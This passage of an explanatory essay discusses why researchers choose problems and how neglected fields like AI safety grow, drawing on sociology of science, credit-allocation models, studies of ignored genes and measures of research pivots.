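# Why researchers choose safety problems and how neglected research fields grow

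## What problem choice and field growth mean, and how they are measured

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on next. Together, these decisions determine which research fields grow and which stay small. Sociologists, economists and historians of science have studied them for decades, mostly separately, and Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, found the work spread over several literatures. Some accounts treat scientists as pursuing rewards, while others stress their surroundings, their identity and the path they are already on. The subject matters in practice because some problems look important but have few people working on them. Many people say this of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

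In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced that he would leave within weeks to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He was speaking at a press conference after winning the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reported that he sees AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks an AI laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, criticized the decision, writing, "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager."

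Mathematics had also become less appealing to Tsimerman. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared training them for a career that might not exist. He enjoys being the first to reach an answer, and he was unsure the work would keep its meaning if machines always got there before him. He also thought he could use his skills to prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the prize, described his departure from academia as temporary and said that he was grieving over it.

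Most problem choices are much smaller than this one, and many are hardly choices. Tsimerman's doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, started him on a problem in analytic number theory, an area he had hoped to avoid when he came to Princeton, and he did not dare ask for another. Years later, when he had a chance at the Fields Medal, he gave up "fun side projects" for work he thought the judges would value. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a blog post by a former scientist who now interviews other scientists, reports that postdoctoral researchers look for jobs they are qualified for, preferably where they have contacts, and that interest in the topic comes "at best a distant third". Scientists seldom discuss problem choice openly, according to *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), and those who get no advice may settle for whatever will produce a paper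 in a valued journal and then a job.

A specialty is a group of researchers who work on related questions and read, cite and train one another. Scientific migration is the movement of researchers from one specialty or discipline to another, which may be closely related or distant. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes leaving robotics after eight years to join the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He stayed within machine learning and expected some of his experience to carry over. Daniel Murfet moved further, from mathematics to AI safety. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the website of the AI safety fellowship programme MATS, he was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, when he left academia to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation.

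Researchers who study migration between fields need a way to tell whether a field is new to a scientist. Neicu and Veugelers (2021), in *Off the beaten path*, followed scientists at a large European university into fields that were new to them, and analysed entry into very distant fields separately. Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, described a study that tracked physicists through the subject codes on their papers. Such codes show that a scientist changed fields, but not why. Surveys and interviews supply reasons, but Xiang and colleagues list the mismatch between scientists' reported motives and their choices as an open gap in the research. Scientists' explanations of their own choices, including Tsimerman's, should therefore be treated with caution.

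Neglectedness is how little work a problem gets relative to its importance, so showing that a problem is neglected takes evidence of its importance as well as a small headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure in which two half-time workers count as one. A commenter compared this with the 690,900 FTEs in British green jobs in 2023, but green jobs include much besides research. The post's author replied that the right comparison is hard to identify, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people while Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation alone. People who think a problem is neglected may try field-building, which is deliberate work to enlarge a research field through grants, courses, fellowships, meetings and institutes.

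### Where AI safety ends

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Keeping a terrorist from using a model to plan an attack is safety work but not alignment, because the problem is the user's aims. Researchers mostly agree that alignment belongs to AI safety but disagree about what else does.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start with the simplest definition of the field. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect evidence that the same people often speak and act otherwise. For example, safety researchers often treat work on biased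 algorithms, misinformation or breaches of privacy as marginal or as a different subject, even though it plainly aims to reduce harm from AI.

The philosophers trace this to two narrower ideas. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in built systems, estimates how likely each one is and proposes ways to lower the risk. Taken strictly, the Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the training of large models. The Safety Conception also excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and on using AI to help people flourish.

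Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the central projects form one field and whether using it would help to reduce harm. On the first test, they note that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. For the second test, they imagine three research communities, each of which uses one of the conceptions to rank projects and pick experts. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks all projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that it would do best. They argue that work on catastrophe would lose out in this community only if it deserved to, and they suspect that it has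 no greater merit than other work.

The practical argument is weaker than it looks. A community that always backed the most useful project would by definition outperform its rivals, but no real community does this, and a wider name may not bring funders and conferences any closer to doing it. A narrow name could even protect a small problem from larger, better-established ones. The explanatory argument is more convincing, but it implies that the field's size is hard to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two teams can run similar experiments while only one presents the result as a step towards safer future systems. A count based on stated aims includes only that team. If the other team adds that aim to its introduction the following year, the field appears to grow even though neither team's work has changed.

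*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws the line elsewhere, limiting safety to settings without an adversary and leaving deliberate attacks to security. Research on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, would then fall outside AI safety, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes it. Most headcounts and recruitment programmes use "AI safety" to mean mainly work on severe harm, which is closer to the Catastrophic Conception than to the broad one.

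### Entrants and leavers

Once someone has fixed a border, simple bookkeeping governs the size of the field:

next year's researchers = this year's researchers × (1 − exit rate) + entrants

Suppose that 200 people work on a problem, that 20% of them leave each year and that 60 newcomers arrive. Next year there will be 200 × 0.8 + 60 = 220. A funder who would prefer 240 can pay for 20 more newcomers, which gives 160 + 80. The funder can also halve the exit rate, perhaps with longer contracts, which gives 180 + 60. Both routes produce 20% growth in the first year, and an observer who saw only the totals could not tell them apart. If the rates then hold, the totals separate:

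| | No change | More entry | Less exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants each year | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Exit rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Researchers now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After 1 year | 220 | 240 | 240 |
| After 5 years | 267 | 334 | 364 |
| After 10 years | 289 | 379 | 461 |
| Eventual size | 300 | 400 | 600 |

The last row follows from the equation because growth stops when leavers equal entrants, which happens when the number of researchers equals entrants divided by the exit rate. In this example, lowering the exit rate eventually produces a larger field than raising intake, because it retains more people each year as the field grows, while the extra intake stays at 20. The equation does not show which route costs less, and a field that keeps everyone may keep people who would do better work elsewhere.

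Researchers may stay in a field for different reasons than the ones that drew them to it. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed more than 700 scientists who worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. They treated the choice of a problem area and the determination to continue with it as separate matters, and compared the pioneers with colleagues who joined after the field had become respectable.

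Exit rates can be high. The Scientist's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* reported on a study of the publishing careers of more than 100,000 scientists in astronomy, robotics and ecology. In the 1960s it took 35 years for half of an entering group to drop out; by the 2010s it took about five. If people left at a constant rate, those figures would correspond to exit rates of about 2% and 13% a year, and the number of entrants needed to keep a field of 1,000 the same size would have risen from about 20 a year to about 130. A growing field also has to replace the people who leave. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical side of AI safety. That growth would require new arrivals equal to 21% of the existing workforce each year if nobody left, or 34% if 13% left. The analysis estimated only net growth, so its results don't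 show which figure is closer to the actual entry rate.

### Counting people, papers and organisations

A count of people comes closest to what the equation requires, but the people first have to be identified. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists known organisations and makes what it describes as an intuitive guess at the FTEs in each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and output. The count covers teams that work on safety full time, so it can miss employees of large laboratories who do safety research occasionally, and the analysis acknowledges that there might be many of them.

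The dataset's figures for past years are less reliable than its present total, because the model applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from that year on. A commenter who remembered 2015 objected that the estimate of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and the author agreed. Overestimating the early years makes later growth look slower than it was. Another commenter noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher.

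Counting people by how they describe themselves takes less work. In 2022 the same author found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some surely moved into the subject, but others may have been doing similar work all along and added the label once it became familiar.

Papers carry names and dates, so the study of astronomers, ecologists and roboticists could date each person's entry by their first article in the discipline's main journal. This works badly for AI safety, where many researchers avoid journals and publish their own work online. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describing the mood of people who expect human-level AI within two years: "We can't be standing around writing." A count limited to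 journals would miss them. Authorship is also a poor guide to who does the work. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* distinguishes those who lead research from those who carry it out, many of them engineers. An engineer may spend years in the field without a first-author paper. The number of papers can also double while the number of people stays the same, if everyone writes more.

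Organisations are the easiest to count, since they have websites and founding dates. But a list of organisations gives a nonprofit with three employees the same weight as the safety team of a large company, and it omits professors working alone. In the LessWrong data, the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%, which suggests the newer organisations tend to be smaller.

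### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count would not show who caused the growth. The counterfactual effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a summer course admits 30 students and 12 of them work in AI safety a year later. If 9 of the 12 would have entered the field anyway, the course added 3 people, although its organisers can truthfully report 12. Nobody can observe how many would have entered anyway, but an evaluator might estimate the number from 30 applicants whom the course narrowly rejected. If 9 of them also work in the field a year later, the estimated effect is 3 people. This estimate is good only to the extent that the two groups were alike to begin with, and they may not have been, since organisers presumably had reasons for choosing one group over the other.

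The amount of work a new researcher adds depends on timing, since someone who would have arrived two years later anyway adds two years of work, not a whole career. Credit can be hard to assign even for one person, such as Tsimerman. In 2025, a year before his announcement, he co-wrote a paper on what he called "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity, and by the time of the prize he had already turned his research towards safety. The OpenAI job may have changed where he works on the problem and how many hours he gives it more than whether he works on it.

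Whether a new researcher adds to the size of the field also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If a laboratory has money for ten safety researchers and fills every post, an eleventh good candidate may improve the team but cannot make it larger. A course that trains such a candidate changes who works in the field without increasing the number of researchers.

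## How researchers weigh one problem against another, and why important ones are left alone

A researcher choosing a problem has to guess how much a solution would matter and how likely they are to reach one. The sociologists Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman made these two judgements central to the early study of problem choice. Merton argued in the 1930s that the needs of shipping, mining and war had steered the work of many seventeenth-century English scientists, so ideas of importance came partly from outside science. Zuckerman later wrote with Jonathan Cole about how scientists compare candidate problems. In *Choosing What to Study*, Weschenfelder (2025) summarises their criteria as significance, feasibility and the time a result will take. Significance depends partly on other people, since colleagues can be uninterested in a problem that fascinates the researcher.

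Feasibility, too, depends partly on who is doing the research, and a question that is hopeless for one group may be routine for another. Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer researchers in the 1980s, described how they construct "do-able" problems by fitting a question to their laboratory's resources, the available funding and their peers' expectations.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that researchers usually put feasibility ahead of importance when they choose problems. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described most research as puzzle-solving within a framework that a whole community accepts. By a puzzle he meant a problem that the framework gives scientists good reason to think they can solve. Urgent problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may not be puzzles, he argued, because they may have no solution. A community that selects for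 puzzles can make rapid progress and still ignore the problems the public cares about most.

The mathematician Richard Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had an "attack", a reasonable idea of how to begin. In *You and Your Research*, he recalled that in his 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories nobody, to his knowledge, had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success would have had enormous consequences, but nobody had an attack. He still faulted most of his colleagues for neglecting important problems, and once asked the chemists at his lunch table why they worked on things that were unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. He thought many great scientists keep a list of 10 to 20 problems that might matter if a method turned up, so that they can be the first to pursue one when it does. His evidence is mostly anecdotes about people who succeeded, and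 he does not count those who kept such a list and got nowhere.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that scientists fight over which problems count as important. In 1975 he described science as a competition for recognition, which only the other competitors can grant. A scientist who picks a problem invests time in the hope of recognition, and people who already have authority have a large say in which problems earn it. Newcomers can extend the work of established figures, which is safe, or try to overturn it and risk getting no recognition.

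Whether more recognition would draw researchers to a neglected problem depends on why they avoid it. If Kuhn and Hamming are right about the problem, researchers avoid it because they can't see how to solve it, and more recognition will do little until someone finds a method. If Bourdieu is right, researchers may avoid a problem they could solve because their peers wouldn't reward them for it.

### The reasons researchers give

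Nelson (2024), in *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*, surveyed 409 researchers who had published in leading public administration and public policy journals. He used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found support for three motives: personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest. These were separate factors, so a researcher who cares about society may or may not care much about promotion. The motives did not closely match the criteria that philosophers and policy scholars recommend. Nelson concluded that such criteria will influence individual choices only if someone translates them into terms that appeal to researchers' own interests.

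Weschenfelder interviewed 18 social scientists, all of whom wanted their research to make a difference to society. Many complained that the funding system pushes them towards whatever is most likely to get money. They often noticed a gap between the work they wanted to do and the work they did, and early-career researchers felt it most.

Interviews and surveys can show that a motive exists, but they are a poor guide to how much salary or security a person would give up for it. Little is known about the causes, either. Xiang and colleagues add that research has yet to explain what scientists must give up to enter or switch topics, and why some topics bring more rewards than others. Working on a popular topic might help researchers succeed, or successful researchers might draw others to their topics.

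### Safe and risky choices in biomedicine

We can study researchers' choices through their publications, without asking about their motives. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used more than six million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, and treated two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. They classified the links published between 1983 and 2008. A "repeat" joins two chemicals that an earlier article had joined, a "new" link joins two familiar chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" involves a chemical that had never appeared before.

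Repeats made up 85.8% of the links, new links 12.4% and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed in 25 years, so scientists tried something new about as often as before, even though the number of untried pairs rose from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Most untried pairs are presumably not worth a chemist's time, so this ratio doesn't measure missed opportunities.

Published novel work drew more citations than published conventional work. Foster and colleagues calculated how much more often a novel project could fail and still earn as many citations, on average, as a conventional one. The last column below applies their ratios to an invented case in which 80% of repeat projects succeed.

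| Type of project | Mean citations | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that novel projects succeed this often. If they are right, scientists who wanted only citations would choose repeats. The researchers argue that some scientists take the risk of novel work because they want exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published novel links more often than typical scientists did.

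The failure rate is the weak point, because failed projects leave no articles and Foster and colleagues had to judge it by plausibility. The prize evidence is also ambiguous, since bold work may win prizes but eminent scientists can also take risks more safely. The penalty for novelty may differ between disciplines. *Sociological innovation through subfield integration* (2014) reports that sociology articles combining subfields, especially ones that researchers rarely combine, drew more citations, and that the observable drawbacks of writing them were minimal.

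### How credit divides labour

Competition for credit can spread researchers across different methods. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed this in 1990 with models of a community choosing between methods. Suppose that ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B a 30% chance, however many people use each. If all ten choose the more promising method, nobody tries B. But if each chemist wants only credit, and the users of a successful method share it equally, B becomes more attractive as more people choose A. With seven chemists on A and three on B, nobody gains by switching. For example, a chemist who moved from A to B would see their expected share of the credit fall from 0.086 (0.60 ÷ 7) to 0.075 (0.30 ÷ 4). If the methods succeed or fail independently, this split gives a 72% chance that at least one works, compared with 60% when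 everyone chooses A.

In 2003 Michael Strevens, also a philosopher, applied this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, under which the first to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets almost none, even a team that finishes a week later. He argued that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and that rewarding only the first success helps to distribute researchers efficiently among competing programmes.

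Both arguments work best when credit reflects the value of the result. Olszewski (2017), in *A theory of citations*, modelled what can happen when credit depends on how many people work on a topic. Each researcher in his model writes one paper, on topic X or topic Y. Some write the better of the two papers they could produce, while others write the one they expect to collect more citations. Only later papers on the same topic can cite a paper, so a paper on a popular topic has more chances to be cited.

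In one of his examples, half of the researchers seek citations, and two thirds of all researchers would do better work on X than on Y. It would be best for two thirds to work on X, but 75% do. Since X then has three times as many researchers as Y, a citation-seeker chooses Y only if their paper on Y would be more than three times as good as their paper on X. Half of the citation-seekers who would do better work on Y therefore write about X. The model is deliberately simple, but it includes an effect that Kitcher's leaves out. A crowded problem puts off researchers who are competing for a fixed prize, because the prize is divided, but it attracts those competing for citations, because more people there will read their work. Someone working alone on a neglected problem doesn't have to share the credit, but may have few colleagues who are able to give it.

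### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has to choose between an established problem and a neglected one. Solving the established problem would be worth 10 to society. Five people already work on it, with a combined 0.58 chance of success, and a sixth would raise that to 0.60. Peers would give the solution 10 units of credit, shared equally among the six. Solving the neglected problem would be worth 100 to society, but peers would give it only 4 units of credit. Nobody works on it now, and one researcher working alone would have a 0.1 chance of solving it.

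| | Established problem | Neglected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Private return | 10 × 0.60 ÷ 6 = 1.0 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Social gain | 10 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.2 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |

A researcher who cares only about credit joins the established problem, although society would gain 50 times as much if they chose the other one. Most of the credit they get from the established problem would otherwise have gone to the other five researchers.

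Three changes would each reverse the decision:

- Credit for the neglected solution rises above 10, since 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.
- The chance of solving it rises above 0.25, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.0.
- The researcher gives enough weight to social gain. With a weight of w, the neglected problem wins when 0.4 + 10w is greater than 1.0 + 0.2w, which happens when w is above about 0.06.

Smaller changes can also work in combination. Credit of 7 and a success rate of 0.15 give a private return of 1.05, just enough to change the researcher's choice.

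Pierson (2022) recommends the third change. She argues that academia often treats two projects that will publish equally well as equally worthwhile, and that researchers should instead discuss a project's likely effect on the world when they decide what to do. In the example, a weight of only 6% is enough because the neglected problem is assumed to be so much more valuable. But the surveys suggest that many researchers already care about society to some extent. If important problems stay neglected anyway, those researchers may doubt that the problems are so valuable, that they could solve them, or that anyone would employ them to try.

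The example also treats a small chance of a large reward as equal to a large chance of a small one, which someone on a three-year contract cannot do. The established problem offers a 60% chance of a shared success, while a researcher who chooses the neglected one has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing to put on a job application. Increasing the neglected problem's credit from 4 to 11 would raise the average return but leave that risk the same. A researcher who comes from another field may also face a pivot penalty, a loss of impact that tends to accompany larger changes of direction.

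### Review panels, leading scientists and outside critics

In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2018), the philosopher Adrian Currie describes several ways institutions can add to the risk. Currie draws on work by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who compared modern science with science before the nineteenth century. Since the Second World War, scientists have depended heavily on grants awarded by panels of their peers. Applicants usually have to set out their goals in advance and promise likely results, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know the right question. The head of a large laboratory who takes a chance on an odd idea also puts the careers of junior staff at risk.

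Those staff have good reason to be cautious. According to a 2017 *Nature* editorial that Currie cites, only three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post. Currie also describes "reputation traps", the philosopher Huw Price's term for subjects that can damage a respectable scientist who merely considers them with an open mind. An opinion essay in Undark (2026) similarly attributes science's aversion to risk to its everyday rituals and incentives. These mechanisms are plausible, but neither Currie nor the essay estimates how many good projects they prevent.

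Leading scientists can deter newcomers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived. The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths. Afterwards, articles by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase fully offset the decline.

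Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on different literature, and their articles were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more articles that reached the most-cited 1%, but no more that fell in the least-cited quarter.

In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals, which suggests that most were not blocking rivals' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. The growth was larger where the star had been more accomplished, which fits their explanation, although they describe that comparison as a correlation. They also found signs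 that outsiders still held back if the star's collaborators controlled funding or journals, or formed a close-knit group.

The study is good evidence that incumbents affect who enters a subfield and which ideas they bring. It is weaker evidence about neglect, because all of these subfields already had an active star. A dominant scientist may keep an approach or a question out of a busy field, but a problem that nobody works on has no dominant scientist to deter newcomers.

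Sometimes people outside science see a gap that researchers do not. Undone science is research that some group says is needed but institutions leave unfunded or ignore. The sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess developed the idea with several colleagues in a 2010 article, which treats research agendas as the outcome of struggles between governments, companies and social movements. In one of its cases, people living near industrial plants collected their own air samples. They worried about short bursts of pollution, but regulators relied on standards based on longer averages, so regulators could not use the official measurements to answer the residents' question.

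In cases like this, a problem may be neglected because the people it affects have no say over budgets or methods, and other groups may have an interest in leaving it alone. The concept of undone science is a reason to ask who judged a problem unimportant and what they stood to lose from an answer. It does not establish that a given piece of undone science deserves funding, since a group can sincerely demand research that would produce no new knowledge.

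### The genes that biologists ignore

Human genes make a good test case because biologists have a nearly complete list of them, so researchers can count the articles on each gene and compare the totals with independent signs of importance. Researchers have no such list for finding which social problems or physical theories science has overlooked.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used data from 36 sources to compare how much genes are studied with how important they appear to be. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a low tolerance for damaging mutations, but they received 13 times as much attention. Biologists do favour important genes, but the difference in attention is much larger than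 the difference in these signs of importance.

Much of the pattern comes from convenience. Stoeger and colleagues trained a model on 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes, none of which described medical importance. Its predictions of the number of publications on each gene had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real totals, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Just 15 features did nearly as well. They included the gene's length, how much RNA it produces in various tissues and its protein's electrical charge, all of which can make a gene easier or harder to study with older methods.

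Early discoveries then attracted more work. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 were 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Research on animals and microbes strengthened this pattern, because biologists were more likely to study a human gene when they had already studied the corresponding gene in a fly or a mouse.

NIH funding followed the same pattern. The model's predictions of NIH spending on each gene had a rank correlation of 0.70 with actual spending, and adding 3,176 features describing known links to disease raised it only to 0.73. The NIH's exploratory grants, which do not require preliminary data, showed nearly the same imbalance. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern only to panels that demand early results. Applicants may propose familiar genes even when the rules allow them to propose others.

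About 27% of the genes had never been the subject of a full publication, although gene-specific data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of these. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody had followed it up until shortly before the study. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, if past trends continued, researchers would need at least five decades to study all genes sufficiently.

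In 2020, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that, even in an emergency, researchers were passing over genes that genome-wide experiments had linked to the disease unless those genes were already relatively well studied. The analysis came early in the pandemic, before there had been much time for follow-up work, and it could not determine how important each gene would turn out to be.

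Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage at which scientists drop unfamiliar genes. Experiments can now test thousands of genes and return a list of "hits", the genes that responded or showed an association. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits at least once, but only 161 of them appeared in a title or abstract. Abstracts have no room for thousands of genes, so most hits had to be left out. But the 161 that scientists chose to mention were already much better studied than the hits as a whole, which had received about as much earlier attention as human genes in general. Scientists who cited these experiments in later articles showed much the same preference for well-studied genes.

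So biologists had detected the unfamiliar genes and then written about the familiar ones. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, articles on less-studied genes have tended to collect more citations than articles on popular ones, so fear of low citations no longer fits the evidence as an explanation. For reports of the large experiments themselves, choosing unfamiliar genes had no clear effect on citations.

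Practical considerations may have more influence. Of 45 factors proposed in earlier work, 33 were associated with whether scientists highlighted a gene. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a widely used catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. A plasmid makes the next experiment easier, but its availability may also result from the gene's popularity, since laboratories tend to make and share materials for the genes they already study. A neglected problem can therefore stay neglected even if nobody is hostile to it and an article on it would do well.

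### Does existential risk need a different kind of science?

Currie's main concern is existential risk, meaning chiefly threats to humanity's survival or to crucial parts of civilisation. Work on these risks focuses on emerging technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. He argues that the incentives of ordinary science suit this work badly because they reward the wrong kind of search.

Currie calls a search "cold" when researchers work methodically through solutions close to what they already expect, and "hot" when they jump to distant ones. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, most people will say 9. Somebody searching cold will try that and similar answers first, while somebody searching hot is readier to test a stranger rule. Currie argues that grants, hiring and reputations all favour cold searches, and often that does no harm. But an existential catastrophe from a new technology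 would have no precedent, so researchers cannot build a model from past cases, and understanding one requires several disciplines at once. Researchers therefore need to consider solutions further from what they expect.

Currie adds that scientists who warn of a danger in their own field put their colleagues' livelihoods at risk as well as their own, because funding and new researchers can quickly leave a technology that starts to look illegitimate. He wants what he calls "well-adapted" science, in which standards and incentives fit the difficulties of the subject.

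The findings on biomedical chemistry support Currie's claim that scientists prefer familiar ground. His claim that existential risk demands hot searches is less well supported. Currie himself notes that asteroids and volcanoes have left a geological record to learn from. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical research in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Those experiments may be a poor guide to more powerful systems, but they let researchers make progress on at least part of the problem by ordinary, methodical means.

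Neglect is also different from a lack of boldness. Studying an ignored gene often requires a standard experiment on an unfamiliar object, which a careful, unadventurous biologist could do very well. Currie allows for something like this when he says that a community of cautious researchers can still explore widely if its groups start far enough apart. Some of those groups would then need to start in the neglected area. A general reward for originality might not bring this about, since original researchers could choose many subjects unrelated to human survival.

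Currie presents his case as an informal argument with many exceptions, and he does not compare existential risk research under different incentives. AI safety has grown while the academic incentives he criticises remained in place, although many of its researchers bypass journals. This growth is compatible with his account of universities, but it also suggests that a field can sometimes grow outside them before grants and promotion are reformed.

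### When nobody can make progress

Some problems may be neglected for the less troubling reason that researchers looked at them and rightly concluded they could not solve them. Hamming gave the example of Einstein, who spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics without significant results. Hamming suggested that Einstein may have attacked the problem too early, or that it may have been the wrong problem. A hundred more physicists might also have failed.

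Research on genes partly supports this view. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) found that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function, and asked whether the cause was social habit or unusual biology. The later work by Stoeger and colleagues points to both. Genes that were hard to study with older methods received less attention from the start, and the unstudied ones still turn up less often in large experiments. Yet scientists now have starting data for most of them, so difficulty helps explain why the neglect began but is less able to explain why it has lasted.

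Neglect can also keep a problem difficult. Methods, data and trained people rarely appear until somebody works on a problem, so it may look hopeless because nobody has spent a few years on it. Funders sometimes try to break this cycle with grants for a chosen subject. This makes sense only if early work could remove the obstacle.

In the worked example, society gains more from the neglected problem if a lone researcher's chance of success is above 0.2%, because 100 × 0.002 equals the 0.2 gained on the established one. The researcher personally gains more from it only if that chance is above 25%. Between 0.2% and 25%, a career-minded researcher avoids the neglected problem even though society would gain more if they worked on it. The problem is difficult enough to justify leaving it alone only when the chance is below 0.2%, whatever the rewards to the researcher.

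With a real problem, nobody knows the chance of success so precisely, and published work is a misleading guide to it. Articles on unfamiliar genes may do well because they are good subjects, or because only the luckiest projects on them were published. Researchers would need records of abandoned projects to tell which explanation is right, and neither Foster and colleagues nor Richardson and colleagues had them.

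## What it costs a researcher to change field

A researcher who takes up a neglected problem often has to leave a field they know. They may need to learn new methods, and the people who judge their next paper may never have heard of them. Outsiders can contribute a lot to a field, as physicists did when they turned to biology and helped launch molecular biology. But researchers who change field tend to face a pivot penalty, mainly in the form of fewer citations.

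### Measuring a pivot

A pivot is a piece of work, or a career step, that lies far from what the researcher did before. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, measured pivots from reference lists. For each author of a new paper, they counted how often the author's papers from the previous three years had cited each journal. They counted the new paper's references in the same way and compared the two lists:

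pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity

To calculate the cosine similarity, one multiplies the two counts for each journal, adds up the products and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The similarity is 1 if both lists cite the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no journal in common.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A eight times and journal B six times. Their new paper cites A three times and an unfamiliar journal, C, four times.

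| Journal | Earlier papers | New paper | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Length of list | 10 | 5 | |

The similarity is 24 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 0.52. The pivot size would have been 0 if the new paper had cited A four times and B three times, and 1 if it had cited only C.

Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A paper on forecasting the spread of the virus, by a researcher who had worked on statistical models of urban crime, had a pivot score of 0.95. A paper on a vaccine candidate, by someone who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza, scored 0.51. A paper on isolating the new virus, by someone who had already published on the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, scored 0.18.

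Hill and colleagues usually score a paper with several authors by averaging the authors' pivots. If an outsider with a pivot of 1 joins four specialists with pivots of 0.2, the paper's score is 0.36. Some papers with modest scores may therefore include a newcomer who joined an experienced team.

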